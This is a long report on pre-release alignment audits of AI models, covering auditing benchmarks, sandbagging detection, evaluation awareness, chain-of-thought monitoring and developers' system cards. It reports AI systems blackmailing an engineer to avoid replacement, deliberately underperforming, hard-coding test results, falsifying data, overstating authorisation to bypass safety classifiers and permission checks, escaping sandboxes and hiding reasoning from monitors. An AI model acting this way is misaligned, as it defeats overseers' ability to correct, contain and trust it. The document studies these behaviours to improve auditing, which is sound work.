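| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat with the model's internal state pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

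The improvement came from running prompts in batches. In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained, which the averages don't show. When given batches of raw text, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Its overall success rate with these batches was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are equal in size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did 2.1 percentage points better.

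Tools that read or alter the model's internals followed a similar pattern. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with mild concealment, made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with mild concealment, and lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points wherever concealment was stronger. They were very useful in some cases. In one document-trained model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, auditors using only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. That rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal states in words. Two of the batch tools, neither of which examined the model's internals, each led to success in 15 runs.

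### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It should concern anyone who judges an audit by which methods the auditor used.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask for a raw-text continuation, it never did. When it could supply the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

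A tool can also distract the agent from more useful questions. With Petri's summaries, the agent found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The test used Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so it provides little evidence about how Petri performs with scenarios written for a particular case.

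The hardest step is forming the right hypothesis. On the model that hard-coded its test results, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor with the same evidence on Heron would have reported that the model knows a lot about programming.

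A better investigator would presumably close some of this gap, as the researchers expect. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. But the existing results are for the weaker agent, and a stronger model under audit may also be better at concealment.

### Asking the model to report on itself

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour in words. They attached the adapter to models that had learned other behaviours by other methods. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs. The researchers reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the current AuditBench figure for batches of raw text is 58.0%, which reduces the lead to about one percentage point.

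The add-on also revealed more than direct questioning in the replicated reward-model game. Across 100 general questions, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 when the researchers asked without it. The model never disclosed that it was trying to score well with reward models. An auditor would have had a list of strange habits and no explanation for them, which counts as a failure under the original game's rules.

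Auditing a frontier model this way is also difficult because the add-on works best on behaviours that the model acquires after the add-on is trained. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours before training the add-on, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. Avoiding this drop requires a clean earlier version of the model, which a developer may have but an outside auditor with only the finished model does not.

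### How often auditors accuse a sound model

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and so did the model in Anthropic's original auditing game. An auditor who always answered "something is wrong" would have been right every time. AuditBench also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a run can count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Neither design yields a false-alarm rate, and without one nobody can tell whether a model that fails an audit is more likely to have a hidden objective than one that passes.

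The little evidence that exists is mixed. Steering a model towards honesty, the least successful method in the table, often made models in AuditBench admit to faults they didn't have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that introspection adapters have a high false-positive rate, because the add-on tends to attribute behaviours from its own training set to models that lack them. Memorisation is one likely reason. *WaXup* (2026) reports that the standard version of a similar add-on, trained on 520 models, had processed each one about 18 times by an early stage of training and quickly memorised them.

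When Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on the two sandbagging models from the British game, 33.0% of its answers described some kind of sandbagging. So did 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. That is a real signal where ten earlier methods had found none, but a weak one. If an auditor began with a 5% suspicion, one such answer would raise it to about 10%:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.330}{0.05 \times 0.330 + 0.95 \times 0.158} \approx 9.9\%$$

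Further answers from the same model would add less than the formula suggests, because they aren't independent.

Methods that translate a model's internal state into prose have a similar weakness. In a natural language autoencoder, one network learns to describe the state in words and another learns to reconstruct the state from that description. Researchers already use these autoencoders in audits before release. However, the training rewards descriptions for helping reconstruction, whether or not they are true, and they often contain invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of invented claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. They also found that longer ordinary training improved reconstruction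 but made the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

One test did include sound models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an auditing agent five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic and made no attempt to hide it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the other two. The design is right, but the sample is far too small. At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, and the catch rate as low as 37%. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, the rate assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 models, auditors would have to examine 29 sound models without flagging any.

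Even then, someone has to certify that the 29 are sound. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their base model's existing habits, and they warn that an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted. The scoring would count that as a wrong guess.

### How the planting changes the result

Two papers from the second half of 2026 cast doubt on using model organisms to measure how well auditing tools work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training until the models showed it about equally often, so that any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would come from how the model had learned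 it.

For most combinations of quirk and tool, the easiest version of the model to read was much easier than the hardest, and no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and base models. One method came closer to real development by mixing the quirk into the data of a normal training stage instead of training it in separately at the end, and the models it produced were often harder to read. Models that learned a quirk by imitating the outputs of another quirky model were generally much harder still. Since real developers don't add faults in a separate final step, this suggests that the usual test models make the tools look better than they are.

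Test models can also make an audit tool look less effective than it would be on a healthy model, because planting a behaviour can damage them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published test models with a hidden decision rule. They found that the quality of conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%. Retraining the 80 models by a gentler method recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate state already favours, improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. In 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, it also worked better the more general knowledge a model had kept (a correlation of 0.76).

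Both papers ran these tests on models of one or two billion parameters, much smaller than AuditBench's, and mostly tested tools that read a model's internals, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But AuditBench found the same dependence on training method in a model of 70 billion parameters, with conversational tools as well. Because the bias can go in either direction, a regulator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every published success rate.

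### From a success rate to a catch rate

The catch rate that matters for a release rule is an average over the faults that real models have:

$$d = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Here *d_k* is the share of faults of type *k* that the audit catches, and *w_k* is the share of misaligned models whose fault is of that type. Auditing games measure *d_k* for the types that researchers plant, but nobody knows any of the values of *w_k*.

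AuditBench's best conversational tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models and 31% on demonstration-trained ones. Its overall success rate on natural faults would be 37% if nine in ten behaved like the demonstration-trained kind, and 79% if nine in ten behaved like the document-trained kind. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training set-ups best resembles a future frontier model, so these data don't establish which figure is more accurate. Natural faults may also resemble neither kind.

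Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In every auditing game, somebody chose the fault, could describe it in a sentence, and trained it into the model on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. An auditor would find the cause of OpenAI's "goblin" habit by comparing reward scores, while a search for documents describing the habit might find nothing. But nobody deliberately trains a natural fault to withstand questioning, and a model with an ordinary bad habit may show it to anyone who sets the right task.

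The games are still useful to a regulator. They are a fair way to compare auditors because everyone faces the same model, and if an auditor misses a planted fault that the model openly displays, there is good reason to distrust that auditor's clean reports. The games have also exposed weaknesses that no list of audit methods would reveal, such as agents that ignore their best tool. But they can't be used to estimate the catch rate on released models, such as the 60% in the earlier example. A direct estimate would require checking how many of the faults that turn up after release had already been reported in the pre-release audit.

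## Whether audits still work when the model knows it is being tested

Suppose an auditor gives Heron, Calder's fictional coding agent, a batch of coding jobs and counts how often it deletes a failing test. The count is useful to customers only if Heron treats the auditor's jobs as it would treat theirs. Suppose Heron deletes failing tests in 4% of the jobs it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be part of an audit. (All figures for Heron are invented.) If it recognises four in five of the auditor's jobs, the auditor measures a rate of 0.8%. Heron then passes a rule that requires a rate below 1%, but still deletes failing tests in 4% of customers' jobs. Running ten times as many audit jobs would make the 0.8% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 4%.

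The measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$m = a\,r_t + (1-a)\,r_u$$

where *a* is the share of the auditor's jobs that the model recognises as tests, *r_t* is its rate of misbehaviour in those jobs, and *r_u* is its rate in the others. The auditor wants *r_u* but sees only *m*, unless something reveals which jobs the model recognised. The chain of thought may do so. If Heron mentions a test in half of the jobs it recognises, the auditor can discard those, and the rate among the rest rises to 1.3%. That is enough to fail Heron, but it is still only a third of the true figure.

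Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may do things in an apparent simulation that it wouldn't do to real people. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation.

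The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the result is weak evidence of how it would act on real networks. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. So an auditor can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought the target was fake.

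### How often models can tell

The simplest measure is the share of runs in which a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over training. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but the rate rose in each comparison.

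Apollo also found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days. Still, the awareness Astra expressed can't explain the whole improvement. If Astra mentioned being tested about as often in this task as it did overall, and was as prone to falsify labels as Sol whenever it didn't, it would have falsified them in roughly a fifth of runs. Astra therefore either behaves better on this task or recognises many more tests than it mentions.

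Researchers can also ask a model directly. Li and colleagues showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the user had a real need. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

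Small differences between models mean little on this measure. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated another's ability by up to 0.08. The model that wrote a transcript also mattered, as every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound, because it can recognise a test without writing that down, and the two bounds are far apart.

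Models also mistake real use for tests. In one part of the study, six models were shown real coding sessions and answered "evaluation" about half the time. If models are this suspicious in ordinary use, one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in much of its real work. But asking the models the question may itself have made them suspicious.

### Changing what the model believes

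To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers can keep the task fixed and change the model's belief about it. One way is to alter the internal state that represents being under test:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's state at one layer, *v* is a direction associated with the idea, and *λ* sets how strongly the state is pushed along *v*. A negative *λ* suppresses the idea. If the push is too strong, the output becomes nonsense. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which steering or removing such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour, so recognising a test does at least sometimes cause a model to behave well during it.

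An auditor who suppresses the direction and sees no change can't conclude that the model behaves the same in use, because the suppression may have failed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that outputs a marker when a situation looks like an evaluation. Telling this model that it was not in an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Steering its internal state was less effective. Telling it that it was in deployment was also much less effective, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Auditors should therefore include the easy check of telling a model that it isn't in a test, although this will presumably work less well once models have learned that auditors do it.

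A high rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show that a model is hiding misaligned goals. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, towards sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A tendency to please testers may make a model notice tests, and may then lead it to act out the misbehaviour they seem to be looking for.

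Making the test harder to recognise avoids some of these problems. OpenAI took 54,218 recorded coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending with simulated tools. When another model was shown the real ending alongside Astra's and had to pick the real one, it chose Astra's 42.6% of the time. Guessing at random would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, which is well below the rates in Apollo's tests but above Sol's 2.8% and the 0.76% in the original conversations.

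In this exercise, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. The awareness of testing that the models expressed therefore doesn't account for Astra's better result, although unexpressed awareness still could.

### Catching deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on tests of its ability to deceive makes a clean alignment audit look more trustworthy than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a British auditing game and found none reliable.

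A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model on certain tests unless a hidden trigger was present. The trigger let the researchers prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. This design could reveal false alarms, which Anthropic's auditing game and AuditBench could not.

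A blue team of similar size spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, prompting the models and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal state. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
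|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, but weaker than its size suggested | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right only about Oak, one of the two sandbagging models. It wrongly accused all three sound models and wrote that Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was the only one anyone should deploy. An accusation from this team was therefore, if anything, evidence that a model was sound. The probes had correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless habits, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

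Training worked better. The team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its scores jumped. This exposed Cedar, and Taylor and colleagues found that it restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a jump doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The final verdicts were right for only two of the five models, partly because the team ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on hacking tasks. Later analysis suggests that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts.

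One blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate a catch rate. The red team also directly trained models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that sandbagged because of its own reasoning might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might resist the retraining.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models to full performance before measuring them, even if no one suspects sandbagging. This works for capability tests, where the auditor only needs to know the most a model can do, but not for the rest of an alignment audit. Training Heron on an example of honest reporting could make it report more honestly, and the auditor would then be measuring a different model from the one Calder sells.

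### What a chain of thought no longer shows

When Heron deletes a test, its chain of thought may show whether it judged the test faulty or wanted a clean report. Auditors have few more direct ways to learn why a model acted as it did. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI says this makes it important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

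To measure how informative the reasoning was, OpenAI had a second model read it and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. This monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in some tests because Astra gave an independent-looking reason for an answer that something else had influenced. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol was more likely to state that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but an auditor of Heron would face the same difficulty either way.

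A separate problem is that models can control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave its models arbitrary rules about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning when a user asks could also do so to mislead an auditor. In one test, just learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make Astra write disproportionately less.

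The chain of thought is still useful despite these results. Most of the evasion occurred when OpenAI told Astra to evade. The company found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task in unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires difficult reasoning should still leave traces. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught almost all of the sabotage. But actions alone rarely distinguish sandbagging from honest failure, and when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it did so without alerting even the monitors designed to catch it.

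The change also weakens part of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. The 53% drop in serious flags came from a monitor that judged misalignment from the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of that drop may reflect faults that the monitor could no longer detect. Astra also did much better than Sol in tests that OpenAI graded by what the model did. But one of those tests, which had a planted, off-limits target, was easier to recognise as a test than the more realistic replayed coding tasks that the monitor checked. It prompted much more reasoning about grading and oversight than those tasks did.

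Future models may reveal even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its work internally before it writes anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that this design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent, since other companies may take the design further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on how readable a model's reasoning must be. Without one, a law could guarantee auditors access to the full chain of thought, but within a few years the chain of thought could show very little of a model's reasoning.

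### The model and the product around it

Even if a model never recognised a test, an audit of the model alone might not describe the product that customers use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the argument as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where *B* is the behaviour of the deployed system, *M* is the model, *S* is what the company builds around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface), and *C* is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises. They imagine two medical services that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the patient's question directly. The other makes the model ask about medical history, medications and allergies first. Testing *M* can't show which service is safer.

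The logic is sound, but it shows only that tests of a model are incomplete, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that such tests remain useful. How much *S* and *C* matter is an empirical question, and their data on it are limited. They scored 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction and found that none measured whether a model helps users check its answers. But these were general benchmarks, such as the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, not the alignment audits that developers run before release.

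They also gave three models the same 15 prompts under four sets of system instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Instructions to state assumptions and suggest ways of checking the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users verify it from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33, and Llama 4 Scout scored lower than it had with plain instructions. Each of these averages comes from only 12 transcripts. The scores also measure a kind of helpfulness rather than deception or sabotage.

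OpenAI's own figures support the argument better. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as data leaks or unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of tests. Adding a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut this to 8.0%. The same policy barely changed Astra's rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. Surrounding instructions can therefore more than halve a model's rate of misbehaviour, but they may not do the same for its successor.

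So an audit of Heron has to state which instructions, tools and permissions it covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a reporting template that includes these details, in which "not measured" is an acceptable answer. That answer is reasonable in a research paper, but a certificate should not cover anything that wasn't measured.

### The access a requirement would have to guarantee

If a law gave auditors only a chat window and a deadline, nobody could interpret their results for a model like Astra. Auditors need the complete chain of thought from both the new model and the one it replaces. Apollo had access to Astra's for two of its three days of testing and never had access to Sol's, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5.

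Auditors also need tests built from real use. Access to usage records may be the most valuable kind, because a model is less likely to recognize these tests and only the developer has the records. Public transcripts are a weaker substitute, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably don't match any company's actual traffic. An auditor could replay customers' conversations on the developer's own systems, so that the conversations never leave the company.

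The auditing agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built did best without white-box access. But an auditor who can only chat with a model can't suppress its internal representation of being tested, and the only method that reliably undid sandbagging in the British game required training the model. A requirement should therefore let auditors alter the internal state of a copy of the model and train it. It should also give them enough time to do both, since 240 person-hours were too few for five models.

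Finally, auditors need the product as customers will get it, with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and notice when any of these change.

Access alone won't make a low score meaningful unless the auditor also reports how many tests the model recognised. In the worst case, all the misbehaviour comes from jobs that the model took to be real, so that

$$r_u \le \frac{m}{1-a}$$

Heron's measured rate of 0.8%, with 80% recognition, allows a true rate of up to 4%, so Heron should not pass a rule with a 1% limit. Astra's measured rate of 0.17% in Apollo's labelling task would keep the upper bound on its true rate below 1% unless it had recognised more than 83% of the runs. These bounds hold only if the tests that a model fails to recognise resemble its real work, and nobody yet knows Astra's true recognition rate.

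## What developers' own audits before release have found

Anthropic began publishing alignment assessments in its system cards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the best-known test, the model was given access to a fictional company's emails, found emails showing that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 covered many topics, including reward hacking, the ability to commit sabotage and evaluation awareness.

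Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic published at least seven system cards, on average less than four weeks apart. The deeper outside audit that Brundage and colleagues priced takes months, so if every model had to undergo one, several audits would have to run at once.

### Better behaviour, higher risk

Besides describing how a model behaved, Anthropic rates the overall risk that misalignment will lead to catastrophic harm. Its risk ratings have often risen even as behaviour improved. *Section 4a*, which summarises part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model is its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, but also that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures, but the model's *System Card* (2026)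 rates its risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Behaviour in the audit | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Best so far | Probably the highest so far |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | July | Better overall than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
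| Mythos 5.1 | September | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | As good as recent models or better on most measures | Low |

The reason is that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people give it more important work. Suppose a new version of Heron, Calder's fictional coding agent, deletes failing tests half as often as the old one, but customers now use it for jobs in which each deletion does three times as much damage. The expected damage per job rises by half. A release rule based only on the audit score would count the new Heron as an improvement, so a rule also has to account for what the model can do and where customers will use it.

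The last "very low" rating in the table is for Opus 5, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the worse rating, "low", to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 had behaved better in its audit than Mythos 5, but Anthropic became less confident because of what its models had done outside the audit. This is a reason to treat the earlier "very low" ratings as somewhat overconfident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low".

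### One audit, step by step

The Mythos 5.1 card shows what such an audit involves. (Anthropic sells the same model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity.)

The assessment first covers the model's use inside Anthropic. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term deception in this monitoring. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic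 rated the incident low in severity.

Such rare behaviour is hard to find in a conventional test. If a model does something once in 10,000 opportunities and an auditor gives it 2,300, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{2300} \approx 21\%$$

A good auditor improves those odds by creating situations that provoke the behaviour, but someone has to think of the situations first. Monitoring real work avoids this problem, although the model is already working on the company's systems when the monitor catches the behaviour.

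Anthropic then reviews the training data. For Mythos 5.1, its staff looked at cases where the model mentioned the grader in its reasoning, and at reward hacking and lying during reinforcement learning. They also examined the environments in which the model had learned to use a computer. Outsiders would find this step the hardest to repeat, and it is the most likely to catch a fault like OpenAI's "goblin" habit at its source.

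The broadest step is an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an explanation of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The audit works much like Petri, with an investigator model that can write the opening words of the target's reply or rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the target on about 30 dimensions, some of which concern the audit's reliability.

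Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse slightly more readily than Opus 5, and it more often believed claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Its overall score was slightly worse, but a bank choosing a coding agent might care much more about false claims of finished work than about that score. An average over 30 dimensions depends on someone's judgement of how much each matters, and a legal threshold based on that average would write that judgement into law.

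In Anthropic's separate honesty tests, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a company instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often, provided it judged the harm to be low. It also answered factual questions more often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

The last steps of the audit check how far the earlier results can be trusted. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals and looked for signs that it had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also measured how well it could evade oversight if it tried, including whether it could deliberately take an action only very rarely. A model with that ability could misbehave too rarely for almost any sample of tests to catch. Mythos 5.1 was among the best of the models Anthropic had tested at controlling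 its written reasoning and at completing a secret side task unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Claude also reviewed the assessment. Such a review may reveal that a summary leaves out an unfavourable result, but it is a poor substitute for independent review, since the reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model under audit. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the card, and outside organisations did some of the testing.

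### From the audit to the rating

The rating depends on much more than the audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases it on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that known faults would cause little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment.

The alignment assessment mainly supports a claim about faults that nobody has found. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has an undiscovered misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, meaning that it isn't confined to particular situations. The company gives four reasons:

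- Its experience with earlier models makes such a fault unlikely.
- Its experience with deliberately adversarial training makes one somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced one.
- The alignment assessment makes one unlikely.

Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. If two checks each miss 20% of misaligned models, only 4% pass both when the misses are unrelated, but 20% do when both checks miss the same models. The first and last of Anthropic's reasons are probably related, because some of its confidence in earlier models comes from auditing them with similar methods. Months of customer use provide more independent evidence, although mainly about faults that customers would notice.

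The report's later defences are weaker against pervasive misalignment. If a model had this fault and it went undiscovered, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on the fault not being there. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more common, and that some forms of misalignment that appear only in particular situations might be more harmful and harder to find.

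The audit could also become less informative through "Goodharting", in which training teaches a model to do well on the tests without making it better aligned. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on this risk and on contamination. Outsiders would struggle to rule out Goodharting because they would need to know which tests influenced the training.

### The November card

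Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The company said that the model underlying both matched or outperformed recent versions on most alignment measures, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

The most striking improvement was in a test of sandbox escapes. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most tasks had no solution inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

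| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The two 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also measured a model's awareness of testing from its internal state. A judge model scored each transcript from the automated audit from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher meant that the awareness appeared to influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

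Could this awareness explain the drop in sandbox escapes? Suppose that both models never escape when they think they are in a test and are equally prone to escape when they don't. If the two percentages also apply to the sandbox scenarios, Mythos 5.2's expected rate is

$$21\% \times \frac{1-0.43}{1-0.35} \approx 18\%$$

The actual rate was 3.1%. Most of the improvement must therefore have another cause, unless Mythos 5.2 recognised the sandbox test far more often than it recognised the automated audit, or recognised tests in ways that Anthropic's tools didn't detect. Training may have made the model more respectful of boundaries in general, or only of boundaries like those in the test.

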